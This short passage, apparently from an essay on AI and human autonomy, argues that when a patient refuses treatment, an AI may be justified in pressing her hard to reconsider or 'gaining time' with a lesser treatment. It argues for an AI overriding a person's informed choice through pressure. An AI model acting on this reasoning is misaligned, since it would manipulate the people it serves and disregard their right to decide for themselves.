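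However, leaving decisions with people can also have irreversible results. A patient who turns down a treatment because she wants to decide for herself may die of an illness the AI would have cured. In such cases, the argument from uncertainty supports whatever keeps her alive and able to choose again, which may mean pressing her hard to reconsider, or gaining time with a smaller treatment she is willing to accept.
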